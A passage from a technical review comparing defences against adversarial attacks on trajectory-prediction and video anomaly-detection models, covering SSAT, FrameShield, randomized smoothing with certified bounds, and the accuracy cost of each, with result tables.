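### Errors under attack

Jiao and colleagues tested SSAT on Argoverse 1, Argoverse 2 and ApolloScape, which together contain more than 250,000 driving scenes. The Argoverse models receive 20 past positions and predict 30, while the ApolloScape models receive six and predict six. The attacker tries to raise the ADE, or to shift the prediction to the right or forward along the road. The attacker is assumed to know the network fully but can influence it only by driving.

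The comparison includes standard adversarial training, smoothing the paths during training or at test time, and two ways of adding training data. "Heuristic" augmentation adds random changes to the past positions. "Data-driven" augmentation adds noise to the latent codes of real histories and decodes them into new histories. All the methods use LaneGCN's feature extractor.

The table gives ADE for the first attack, lateral error for the second and longitudinal error for the third, all in metres. The fourth column shows the best of the four smoothing and augmentation methods in each row. The last two columns average over models trained on each of the three attacks.

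| Attack | Data | No defence | Best smoothing or augmentation | Standard adversarial training | SSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | Argoverse 1 | 5.17 | 4.32 | 3.79 | 3.51 |
| ADE | Argoverse 2 | 4.52 | 3.51 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| ADE | ApolloScape | 3.93 | 3.49 | 3.68 | 2.90 |
| Lateral | Argoverse 1 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Lateral | Argoverse 2 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Lateral | ApolloScape | 1.54 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
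| Longitudinal | Argoverse 1 | 3.78 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 1.76 |
| Longitudinal | Argoverse 2 | 3.17 | 2.42 | 1.89 | 1.44 |
| Longitudinal | ApolloScape | 3.42 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 1.26 |

SSAT has the lowest error in every row. The paper's headline figure of 73% is the fall in lateral error on ApolloScape, from 1.54 to 0.41 metres. Standard adversarial training only reduces this error to 1.15 metres, but data-driven augmentation reduces it to 0.54 metres without any attacks during training, so most of the improvement does not require SSAT. The paper gives 32% as the smallest improvement over the original model, although its figures for ADE on ApolloScape give 26%.

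On Argoverse 1, SSAT lowers the lateral error by only 6 centimetres compared with standard adversarial training, from 0.67 to 0.61 metres. Its advantage is much larger against longitudinal attacks, where the latent label is a number rather than a category. This weakens the idea that the method works because it restores categories. SSAT also adds a ten-number latent space and discriminators to standard adversarial training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A version of SSAT without latent labels kept most of the longitudinal gain on Argoverse 1 but none of the lateral gain, so the manoeuvre labels do seem to reduce the lateral error by a few centimetres.

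ApolloScape may suit the latent labels better than Argoverse does. The learning rate for the path loss was only 10 times that for the labels on ApolloScape, compared with 50 times on Argoverse, so the labels had more influence relative to the recorded path. ApolloScape's histories are also shorter, so the labels may have more to contribute.

On all three data sets, SSAT's average lateral error under attack still exceeds 0.3 metres, which is generally enough to enter the next lane. SSAT also loses some accuracy on ordinary scenes. A variant called Mixup-SSAT reduces this loss by mixing attacked and unattacked scenes. Jiao and colleagues report that SSAT did better than standard adversarial training on Argoverse 1, even with fewer attacked examples.

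The strength of the attacks is slightly uncertain. The main text limits the change in position to one metre, while the supplement lists PGD budgets of 0.2 for ADE attacks and 0.3 for directional ones. If these budgets are in metres, the attacks used less than a third of the stated limit. The budgets may instead limit the change in the car's movement from one position to the next, and these changes can add up to more than a metre over a history.

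SSAT remains one of the main examples of adversarial training for path prediction. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) lists it among a few defences and calls for more work on attackers who cannot see inside the model, because most driving systems do not give attackers that access.

### Frame labels for video

In research on classifiers, such as *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025), SSAT means semi-supervised adversarial training in general, including the pseudo-label method that Uesato and colleagues studied. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) uses pseudo-labels to add detail where the existing labels are too coarse. These pseudo-labels apply to a detector's output, not its latent space, but they also supply adversarial training with categories that the data lack.

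The task is to find the frames of a surveillance video that show something abnormal, such as a fight or a road accident. Labelling every frame is expensive, so the training data record only whether each video contains an anomaly somewhere. The detector splits a video into chunks of 16 frames and gives chunk i an anomaly score Sᵢ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training compares the highest score with the video's label y, using cross-entropy:

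L = cross-entropy( max over i of Sᵢ, y )

Taking the maximum over chunks makes attacks on this loss weak, as taking the minimum over guesses does in a best-of-K loss. The gradient passes only through the highest-scoring chunk, so the attack barely changes the rest of the video. An attacker who targets the finished detector can alter every frame. On UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, Nafez and colleagues attacked an undefended detector through the video-level score, and its AUROC within the anomalous videos was 0.512. When they attacked every frame's score, the AUROC was 0.000.

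FrameShield therefore constructs a label for every chunk:

- Every chunk of a normal video is normal, so these labels are correct.
- For anomalous videos, a detector first trains on the video labels without attacks. Each chunk that it then scores above 0.5 gets the pseudo-label "abnormal", and the others get "normal".
- Synthetic anomalies come from normal videos. The program finds a prominent region in one frame, distorts it severely and moves the distorted patch along a curve through the following frames. Since the program creates the anomaly, it knows exactly which frames contain it.

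The detector then trains on all these videos with ten-step PGD attacks, summing the cross-entropy over every chunk. The table shows what each kind of label contributes to the AUROC under a 1,000-step attack, first over all the test videos and then over only the anomalous ones, where the detector has to find the anomaly within the video. TAD contains traffic videos, and MSAD covers many kinds of scenes.

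| Constructed labels | TAD, all | TAD, anomalous | UCF-Crime, all | UCF-Crime, anomalous | MSAD, all | MSAD, anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 0.732 | 0.071 | 0.713 | 0.154 | 0.642 | 0.217 |
| Synthetic anomalies only | 0.703 | 0.187 | 0.682 | 0.394 | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Both | 0.772 | 0.300 | 0.787 | 0.534 | 0.762 | 0.602 |

The two kinds of label work better together than alone. Adversarially trained versions of four older detectors scored at most 0.23 over all videos on TAD, MSAD and ShanghaiTech, while FrameShield scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The abstract's average improvement of 71.0% matches the gap in percentage points between FrameShield and MGFN, an older detector with no defence, so it overstates the gain over other defended models.

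Finding the anomalous frames within a video remains difficult. Under attack, FrameShield scores below random guessing (0.5) on TAD and only slightly above it on UCF-Crime. Its high scores over all videos mostly reflect its ability to tell normal videos from anomalous ones, a task for which it had real labels.

Nafez and colleagues also tested a consistency target, replacing the cross-entropy against constructed labels with a version of the TRADES loss, which uses the detector's own output on the undisturbed input as the target. The AUROC under attack over all videos fell from 0.871 to 0.789 on ShanghaiTech, and by 0.11 to 0.16 on TAD, UCF-Crime and MSAD. The constructed labels therefore protected the detector better on this task, even though they are partly wrong.

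All these results use a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual budget for images. With a budget of 1/255, training became unstable on ShanghaiTech even with real frame labels, so better labels would not be enough to withstand larger attacks.

### Wrong, missing and coarse labels

A wrong label can do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Suppose a chunk shows a fight but has the pseudo-label "normal". The attack raises the chunk's anomaly score, which makes the features of the fight stand out more, and the training step then trains the model to classify those features as normal. Uesato and colleagues found that image classifiers tolerated many wrong pseudo-labels. However, their first model had learned from a correct label for each image, whereas FrameShield's first model had learned only from labels for whole videos.

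The rule that produces the labels also affects robustness. When Nafez and colleagues lowered the threshold for "abnormal" from 0.5 to 0.3, the AUROC under attack within ShanghaiTech's anomalous videos fell from 0.619 to 0.217, and when they raised it to 0.7, the AUROC fell to 0.234. The score over all videos hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the drop.

Vehicle manoeuvre labels are most likely to be missing where they would be most useful. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane without clearly changing lanes may get no label, yet a small attack could easily change how the network interprets its motion. Discriminators still shape the latent space for such cars, but they cannot determine the right manoeuvre for an individual car.

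Ambiguous cars that do have a label create another difficulty. Suppose half the cars that slow down in a certain way before a junction turn left and half turn right. Cross-entropy is lowest when the encoder gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which is correct. But samples from the categorical distribution are always a single manoeuvre, so the discriminator can easily tell the mixed output from a real sample, and L_G pushes the encoder towards choosing one direction. When that direction is wrong, the algorithm may give the label extra weight, even though nobody could have predicted the turn from the history.

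A fixed label can also be wrong because the attack resembles a real manoeuvre. Every car that changes lanes has moved sideways by one metre at some point. Training a model to classify a one-metre drift as "moving forward" could make it slower to recognise real lane changes. SSAT limits this risk by also training on correctly labelled cars that do change lanes, but the attacked histories and the real lane changes may look alike for the first second or so.

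The three manoeuvre categories are also coarse. SSAT puts left lane changes and left turns in the same category. For the car at the start of this section, those two manoeuvres end about 9 metres apart, so a predictor can keep the category right and still make a large error.

Someone also has to know before training begins which categories matter. This was fairly easy for vehicles, because traffic engineers had already studied headway and drivers signal their turns. Electricity demand has no equally natural classes. A developer could label working days or heatwaves, but a forecaster can recognise a heatwave and still be wrong by 500 megawatts, because most of what matters in the forecast varies within each category.

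## Smoothing the inputs instead of training against attacks

When there are no class labels, a developer can skip adversarial training and instead add random noise to many copies of an input, run the model on each copy and combine the outputs. This method doesn't need an attack to train against or a correct output for an altered input, and it can work on a trained model without retraining.

Randomized smoothing comes from classification. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, then outputs the class that the original model predicts most often. An attack shifts all the noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with σ, their distribution changes little and few votes can change. If a share p of the copies, more than half, vote for the winning class, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here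 Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this length is 0.64. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built an ImageNet classifier that is provably right on 49% of images for any change shorter than 0.5.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

The noisy outputs of a regression model are usually all different, so there is no majority. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, take their average instead:

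g(x) = E[ f(x + e) ]

Here f is the original model, called the base model, and e is the noise.

Averaging leaves a linear model unchanged because the noise cancels out. In the earlier example with a true slope of 1, a model with the correct slope keeps it after smoothing, whereas standard adversarial training lowered the slope to 0.68. The smoothed output can therefore still follow a real change in the input, but smoothing also gives a linear model no protection. It only reduces sensitivity that varies over distances similar to the noise or shorter, such as a sudden jump in the output, and it also blurs real features of that size. For the V-shaped function f(x) = |x| and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smoothed output at x = 0 is 0.08 instead of 0.

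A mean is also sensitive to extreme outputs. Suppose seven noisy copies of a car's history give these predictions of its distance from the lane centre, in metres: −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 7. The mean is 1 metre and the median is 0. If the attacker raises the extreme prediction from 7 to 70 metres, the mean rises to 10 metres but the median stays at 0. The attacker would have to make four of the seven predictions extreme to move the median outside the range of the ordinary ones.

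*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median. The method sorts the outputs, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

They calculate how much trimming helps when each noisy output has a 90% chance of falling in an acceptable range. With 50 copies and no trimming, one bad output could ruin the mean, so an acceptable result is guaranteed only if all 50 outputs are acceptable, which has about a 0.5% chance. Discarding 15% of the outputs from each end raises the guaranteed chance of an acceptable result to 94%, and discarding 20% raises it to 99%. Trimming less than about 14% from each end would give a weaker guarantee than a single noisy run.

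### How far the output can move

A guarantee for regression has to say how far the output can move, since there is no class to preserve. For a median, the bounds come from the noisy outputs themselves. If an attack has a length of at most R, the smoothed output stays between two percentiles of the outputs on the unattacked input:

q( Φ(−R/σ) ) ≤ smoothed output ≤ q( Φ(R/σ) )

q(u) is the value below which a share u of the noisy outputs lies, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2 metres, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the noisy outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the median can move by at most 0.2 metres.

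The mean has no such bound unless the outputs have a fixed range, because a single output could be arbitrarily large. Suppose a developer clips every prediction to between −10 and 10 metres, and the mean is 0. For the same R and σ, the standard bound allows the mean to move by up to 3.8 metres. This bound is so loose because it depends only on the range and the mean, not on how closely the outputs cluster.

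Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues instead fix an acceptable range and count the noisy outputs inside it. They tested this on a system that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. In one large outdoor scene, a trimmed mean with a 5-metre tolerance gave nearly the same certified errors as the *RS-Reg* method with a tolerance three times as wide. Their method gave no guarantee for some photographs with poor lighting or obstructed views.

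In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) object that counting outputs inside a range discards information about how the function behaves. They also point out that the range surrounds the base model's output, although the user relies on the smoothed model. Their own guarantee limits how far the smoothed output can move from its value on the unaltered input. Like a consistency target, it needs no recorded value, so a developer can compute it for a new input.

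If C is the variance of the noisy outputs and ε is the largest acceptable change in the smoothed output, their simplest certified length is

R = σ · √( log(1 + ε²/C) )

For σ = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 1, this gives 0.42. Measuring the gradient of the smoothed model improves the result. For example, if the function is a straight line with slope 2, noise with σ = 0.5 also gives a variance of 1. But changing the output by 1 takes an input change of 0.5, which is exactly what the formula with the gradient gives.

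Zhang and Frank tested their method on a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, with a tolerance of six years. When the method used the gradient and the known range of ages, the average certified length was 2.15. The trimmed mean averaged 0.82 and certified nothing for 59 of the 100 photographs. The method estimates the variance and gradient from a limited number of noisy copies, so its guarantee can occasionally be wrong. In a separate test on rotated digits, PGD broke the guarantee for two of 100 images.

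### Noise on positions and noise on controls

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues compared two kinds of noise for randomized smoothing on vehicle paths in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026). Position noise shifts each recorded position independently, which can make a smooth drive look jerky. If positions are recorded 0.2 seconds apart, noise of 0.25 metres changes the apparent speed between two consecutive positions by about 1.8 metres per second. Control noise alters inputs such as acceleration, and a model of the vehicle's motion computes the new positions, so the resulting paths are less likely to contain impossible manoeuvres. Schumann and colleagues scaled the control noise so that both methods would move the positions by roughly the same amount.

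The base models were ADAPT and Trajectron++, a conditional variational autoencoder. The datasets were L-GAP, which contains left turns across oncoming traffic in a driving simulator, and rounD, which covers roundabouts. The attacks used PGD on the vehicle's controls to raise the ADE, with limits of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre. Each smoothed prediction was the mean of 20 model runs.

The table gives the ADE in metres under the one-metre attack, with noise of 0.25 metres. The last two columns are for models also trained on noisy histories, which the researchers tried only on rounD.

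| Model and data | No smoothing | Position noise | Control noise | Position noise, also in training | Control noise, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.56 | – | – |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 2.95 | 2.72 | 1.43 | – | – |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 6.34 | 2.71 | 4.88 | 1.72 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.57 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

Schumann and colleagues stress that each model had one setting that always lowered the error under attack without retraining: position noise of 0.25 metres for Trajectron++ and control noise of 0.25 metres for ADAPT. However, they identified these settings from the same results. The wrong kind of noise could also raise the error. On rounD, position noise more than doubled ADAPT's error, and control noise of 1 metre raised Trajectron++'s error from 4.99 to 10.60 metres under the weakest attack.

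The attacks may also have been poor tests of the smoothed models. With position noise of 1 metre, ADAPT's error on L-GAP was 6.58 metres without an attack and 5.72 metres under the one-metre attack. Because the attack lowered the error, leaving the history unchanged would have done more damage. The attacks therefore seem to have targeted the unsmoothed model, and an adaptive attack designed against the smoothed model might do more damage than the table shows.

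Training on noisy histories helped Trajectron++ considerably. Smoothing gives the base model only noisy inputs, so the base model has to handle them well, which is why Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein also suggest training on noise. This training still uses the recorded path as its target, so the method is no longer fully independent of targets. Developers can also combine smoothing with adversarial training. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) attributes record certified lengths under Euclidean attacks to this combination. For a regression model, it would again require choosing a target for the attacked input.

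### Certified bounds for pedestrian paths

Schumann and colleagues measured errors under particular attacks but did not compute guarantees. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) had already computed guarantees for pedestrians in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*. Their models read nine past positions and predict the next 12. The smoothed predictor runs 100 noisy copies of the input through a denoiser and the base model, then takes the median or mean of each predicted coordinate. The median gave considerably tighter bounds than the mean.

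The denoiser is a Wiener filter, a standard statistical method for separating a signal from noise. At the same final displacement error of 1.2 metres, the filter reduced the average distance between the predicted endpoint and the farthest point of its certified region from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

The smoothed version of the EqMotion predictor had a final displacement error of 1.14 metres on unaltered histories. For any change up to 0.1 metres long, the guarantee limited this error to 2.07 metres on average. The predicted path collided with another pedestrian in 10.6% of the examples, but the certified region contained at least one neighbour in 57%. A planner that treated the whole region as occupied would therefore predict conflicts in more than half of these scenes and probably brake far too often.

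*TrajRS*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, certifies an error limit instead of a region. It adds noise to the pedestrian's and neighbours' histories, and checks whether the predictions from each noisy copy are within a distance s of the recorded future path, measured by ADE. If p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that pass, the certified length is σΦ⁻¹(p), as for a classifier with two classes, "safe" and "unsafe". This guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies would still pass after any change to the histories up to that length.

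The two guarantees in *TrajRS* differ in what a noisy copy must do to pass:

- For the best prediction, the model produces 20 paths from each copy, and the closest one must be within s of the recorded path.
- For all predictions, the model produces many paths from each copy, and at least 99% of them must be within s, as judged by a statistical test.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested the best-prediction guarantee on 500 examples from the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings, with s = 2 metres and 10,000 noisy copies per example. The share of examples with a guarantee fell gradually as the change grew, then dropped to zero at a limit set by the noise and the number of copies. By the formula, that limit is about 3.2σ, or 0.32 to 3.2 metres for the noise levels they used.

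They published results covering every prediction for selected pedestrians. The table gives all certified lengths, in metres, for the pedestrian used earlier to compare MID and AgentFormer, with σ = 0.3 metres and 1,000 noisy copies.

| Smoothed model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
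| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

This noise level and number of copies allow a value of at most 0.73, even if every copy passes. The true limits for Trajectron++ and MID could be higher, so the table does not show which is more robust.

Both *TrajRS* guarantees compare predictions with the recorded future, so they can be used to evaluate a model on old data but cannot protect a car in traffic, where nobody knows the future path. The same limit applies when Bahari and colleagues certify the best of several predicted paths. The recorded value is no longer a training target in these methods, but they still use it to determine whether a prediction counts as safe. Bahari and colleagues' bounds for a single predicted path avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's outputs.

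### Smoothing a single history

The smoothing that Zhang, Hu and colleagues proposed for vehicle paths in 2022 evens out the path itself instead of combining predictions from many noisy copies, so it takes little compute but offers no guarantee. A simple version would replace each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If an attack shifts successive positions by 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3 metres sideways, the middle shift becomes 0.1 metres. But if the shifts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, the middle one stays at 0.2. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore choose a steady drift, which is also easier for a car to drive than a zigzag. Schumann and colleagues chose attacks on the vehicle's controls partly because simple filters cannot easily detect them.

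Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticise earlier path defences, including those of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, arguing that stronger attacks often defeat defences without guarantees. Their cited evidence comes from attacks that broke defences for image classifiers, not path smoothing. The criticism is plausible because a simple filter's weakness is easy to see, but it doesn't show how much protection the 2022 method would lose. A valid certificate avoids this uncertainty because it covers every attack up to the certified length, including adaptive ones.

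### Repeated runs, small changes and impossible paths

Smoothing adds computation to every prediction, whereas adversarial training adds it only during training. The extra computation is manageable when a median of 100 runs is enough. Bahari and colleagues ran all the copies in parallel on one graphics card and needed less than 0.1 seconds per prediction. Certifying all predictions in *TrajRS* took 1,000 paths from each of 1,000 noisy copies, or a million paths for one pedestrian, which would be hard to do while driving.

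The certified changes are also small. R limits the total length of the change across the whole history, so an attacker who shifts all nine of a pedestrian's positions equally can move each by only 3.3 centimetres within the 0.1-metre limit. An attack that moves 20 positions of a vehicle by a metre each has a length of about 4.5 metres. Adding more noise would certify larger changes, but it would also hide more of the real movement.

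Images have the same problem on a larger scale. The age-estimation model in Zhang and Frank's test received noisy photographs with 12,288 pixel values. Changing each value by the usual 8/255 produces a change with a total length of 3.5, well beyond the average certified length of 2.15.

Combining paths can also produce one that no vehicle could drive. If half the noisy copies at a roundabout give a path to the left of the central island and half give a path to the right, the average path goes straight across the island. Taking the median of each coordinate does not always help. For example, if the predicted endpoints for three copies are 8 metres ahead and 8 to the left, 8 ahead and 8 to the right, and 15 metres straight ahead, the median is 8 metres straight ahead. The car then appears to slow down sharply, which none of the three predictions showed.

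*TrajRS* therefore uses medoids. A medoid is the path with the smallest total distance to all the others, so it is always a path that the model predicted. For the three endpoints above, it is the one 15 metres straight ahead. This avoids an impossible path, but a planner that receives only the medoid cannot account for the chance that the car will turn.

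## What the defences cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs

A self-driving car meets far more ordinary drivers than attackers, so a defence that makes every ordinary prediction slightly worse can do more harm than good. Researchers disagree about whether a robust model must make larger errors on unaltered inputs. Jiao and colleagues treat accuracy on these inputs and robustness as a trade-off to balance. The 2026 study *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* claims that smoothing can avoid the trade-off.

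### The exact trade-off in linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out the trade-off for linear models with normally distributed features. In the simplest case, the features are independent with a variance of 1, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget ε. Let w₀ be the true weights, σ² the variance of the noise in the recorded values and w the model's weights. The mean squared error on ordinary inputs is

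C = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖²

and the mean squared error under attack is

A = C + 2ε‖w‖ · √(2C/π) + ε²‖w‖²

The formula for A averages the worst-case loss (|r| + ε‖w‖)² over all inputs. The residual r is normally distributed with variance C, so the average of |r| is √(2C/π).

C is lowest at the true weights, but shorter weights reduce how much the attacker can change the prediction. The table shows both errors when the true weights have length 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the budget is 0.3.

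| Weights, as a share of the true ones | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.569 |
| 85% | 1.023 | 1.499 |
| 73% | 1.073 | 1.483 |

The last row has the lowest possible error under attack. Shrinking the weights to 85% achieves about four-fifths of that improvement with less than a third of the increase in clean error. Clean error barely changes near its minimum, so the first gains in robustness raise it only slightly, while the last gains raise it much more.

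For a linear model, the lowest achievable pairs of ordinary and adversarial error form a curve, and no amount of data or computation can get below it. Adversarial training on limited data gives errors above this curve. The trade-off depends on noise, as does the shrinkage in Xing's two-stage method. Without noise, the true weights minimise both errors unless the attack budget is large.

### A cost that unlabelled data can remove

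Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe a different drop in accuracy, caused by having too few training examples. They study noise-free linear regression in which one set of weights is perfect on both ordinary and altered inputs. Training on altered inputs with correct targets can still raise the error on ordinary inputs.

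Suppose a model has two independent features that average zero and have variances of 1 and 9. The true output equals the first feature, so the correct weights are (1, 0). The only training record has both features at zero and a target of zero. Any weights fit this record, and the smallest are (0, 0), which give a mean squared error of 1.

Adding an altered copy of the record, with both features raised by 1 and the correct target of 1, forces the two weights to add up to 1. The smallest such weights are (0.5, 0.5). The clean error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, because the model now puts half its weight on an irrelevant feature that varies a lot.

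Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, which uses additional, unlabelled inputs. It fits the ordinary and altered records while changing the first model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs as little as possible. In the example, this means minimising w₁² + 9w₂² subject to w₁ + w₂ = 1, which gives weights of (0.9, 0.1) and reduces the clean error to 0.1. They prove that in noise-free linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a higher clean error than the first model.

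The proof holds only if the altered inputs have correct targets. If the trainer had kept the recorded target of zero, the weights would have stayed at (0, 0) and the unlabelled inputs would not have helped.

Jiao and colleagues argue that few methods for balancing accuracy and robustness carry over to path prediction, because it has no class labels and is more sensitive to errors in added data. The lack of class labels cannot be the only obstacle, since Raghunathan and colleagues prove their result for regression. Unlabelled data may be less useful in forecasting because the outcome to be predicted is usually recorded soon afterwards, so little data stays unlabelled.

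### Measured changes in clean error

The table compares defended and undefended models within each study. The ADE figures, in metres, come from Jiao and colleagues for Argoverse and ApolloScape, Cao and colleagues for AgentFormer, and the 2026 study for smoothing. The smoothing rows use noise of 0.25 metres, without retraining. The last three rows are mean squared errors from Nguyen and Raff.

| Defence | Model or data | Undefended | Defended | Change |
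|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Argoverse 1 | 1.43 | 1.67 | +17% |
| SSAT | Argoverse 1 | 1.43 | 1.75 | +22% |
| Mixup-SSAT | Argoverse 1 | 1.43 | 1.64 | +15% |
| Standard adversarial training | Argoverse 2 | 0.79 | 1.06 | +34% |
| SSAT | Argoverse 2 | 0.79 | 1.20 | +52% |
| Mixup-SSAT | Argoverse 2 | 0.79 | 1.07 | +35% |
| Standard adversarial training | ApolloScape | 1.78 | 1.87 | +5% |
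| SSAT | ApolloScape | 1.78 | 1.87 | +5% |
| Mixup-SSAT | ApolloScape | 1.78 | 1.86 | +4% |
| Standard adversarial training, 0.5 m | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1.86 | 2.52 | +35% |
| RobustTraj, 0.5 m | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1.86 | 1.91 | +3% |
| Standard adversarial training, 1 m | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1.86 | 2.56 | +38% |
| RobustTraj, 1 m | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1.86 | 1.95 | +5% |
| Smoothing, position noise | Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.471 | −0.4% |
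| Smoothing, position noise | Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 0.341 | +194% |
| Smoothing, control noise | ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.164 | −0.4% |
| Smoothing, control noise | ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.494 | −8% |
| ANSR | Boston house prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | +1% |
| ANSR | Murders | 1,840 | 252 | −86% |
| ANSR | CT slice position | 94.1 | 145 | +54% |

The percentages in the last column are a poor way to rank the defences because they depend heavily on the baseline. An extra 0.225 metres nearly tripled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD, but would add only 12% to AgentFormer's. The choice of measure also matters. If every error grows by 10%, ADE rises by 10% but mean squared error rises by 21%. AgentFormer's score counts only the best of five paths, so the other four could get worse without affecting it. The attack budgets differ too, and training against weaker attacks usually reduces accuracy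 less. Comparisons within one study, on the same data and with the same budget, are much safer.

### How much of SSAT's cost comes from the autoencoder

On ordinary scenes, SSAT was less accurate than standard adversarial training on Argoverse 1 and 2 and equally accurate on ApolloScape. The latent labels may not have caused the lower accuracy, because SSAT's autoencoder also compresses each scene's features.

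The undefended model's error of 1.43 metres on Argoverse 1 probably already includes the effect of the autoencoder. Jiao and colleagues give 1.32 metres for LaneGCN alone, and they say the autoencoder slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary scenes because of its compression. The undefended model's lateral and longitudinal errors under attack, 1.66 and 3.78 metres, also match those they list elsewhere for the version with the autoencoder. Without it, the errors are 1.58 and 3.59 metres. However, the undefended model's ADE under attack, 5.17 metres, matches the version without the autoencoder, though the two versions' ADEs differ by only a centimetre.

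The complete SSAT system raises the clean error by 33% from a baseline of 1.32 metres. Adding the autoencoder accounts for about 0.11 metres of the increase, and the adversarial training that follows accounts for about 0.32 metres. Standard adversarial training seems to start from LaneGCN without the autoencoder, which would mean that it raises the error by 0.35 metres, or 27%. If so, the autoencoder's compression explains SSAT's extra clean error on Argoverse 1, and training with latent labels adds no more error than standard adversarial training.

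Data-driven augmentation protected almost as well as SSAT against lateral attacks on ApolloScape, but it raised clean error by 26% there, 75% on Argoverse 1 and 152% on Argoverse 2. Adding random changes to the positions raised clean error by only 13% on ApolloScape, 8% on Argoverse 1 and 23% on Argoverse 2, though it protected less well against lateral attacks.

### What Mixup-SSAT recovers

SSAT computes its losses only on altered histories. Mixup-SSAT adds ordinary scenes back into the training using MixUp. In its original form, MixUp blends two training examples into one by taking the same weighted average of their inputs and of their targets. Jiao and colleagues mix attacked scenes with ordinary ones and adjust the ratio to favour robustness or accuracy. Their published results use a ratio of 2.

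Mixing an attacked history with the unaltered history of the same car has much the same effect as a smaller attack budget. With equal weights, a shift of 0.6 metres becomes 0.3 metres, and the recorded path stays the target. Mixing data from two different cars is riskier, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is a path straight ahead, which neither car took.

On Argoverse 1 and 2, Mixup-SSAT recovers about a third of the accuracy that SSAT loses on clean inputs, but on ApolloScape it recovers only 1 centimetre out of 9. It also raises the ADE under attack from 3.51 to 3.73 metres on Argoverse 1, from 2.67 to 3.33 on Argoverse 2 and from 2.90 to 3.17 on ApolloScape. The trade-off is clearly favourable only on Argoverse 1, where Mixup-SSAT gives up about an eighth of SSAT's protection.

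Mixup-SSAT also allows a fairer test of the latent-label approach, because its clean error is within 0.03 metres of that of standard adversarial training on all three data sets. Its error under attack is lower in eight of nine comparisons. The exception is lateral attacks on Argoverse 1, where its error is 0.72 metres, compared with 0.67 for standard adversarial training. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the labels, the autoencoder or the mixing.

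### Why RobustTraj loses so little

In Cao and colleagues' tests on three models, standard adversarial training raised the average displacement error (ADE) on clean inputs by 34% to 38%, while RobustTraj raised it by 3% to 6%. With the half-metre budget, RobustTraj reduced the small AgentFormer's error at the last predicted position from 4.41 to 4.36 metres.

The inherent trade-off probably explains only part of the accuracy lost in standard adversarial training. In the linear example, halving the budget from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the most robust model's loss of accuracy on clean inputs by more than three-quarters. For AgentFormer, halving the budget from 1 metre to 0.5 only reduced the clean error from 2.56 to 2.52 metres. This fits Cao and colleagues' explanation that unstable training makes the model neglect its input.

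The ablations show which parts of RobustTraj restore accuracy. Without a defence, the small AgentFormer had an ADE of 2.05 metres on clean inputs. With a one-metre attack budget, standard adversarial training raised this to 2.78, while training on deterministic attacks alone raised it to 2.55. The penalty on changes in the features brought it down to 2.31, training on unaltered histories to 2.19, and the generated paths to 2.11. The deterministic attack therefore accounts for about a third of the accuracy that RobustTraj recovers.

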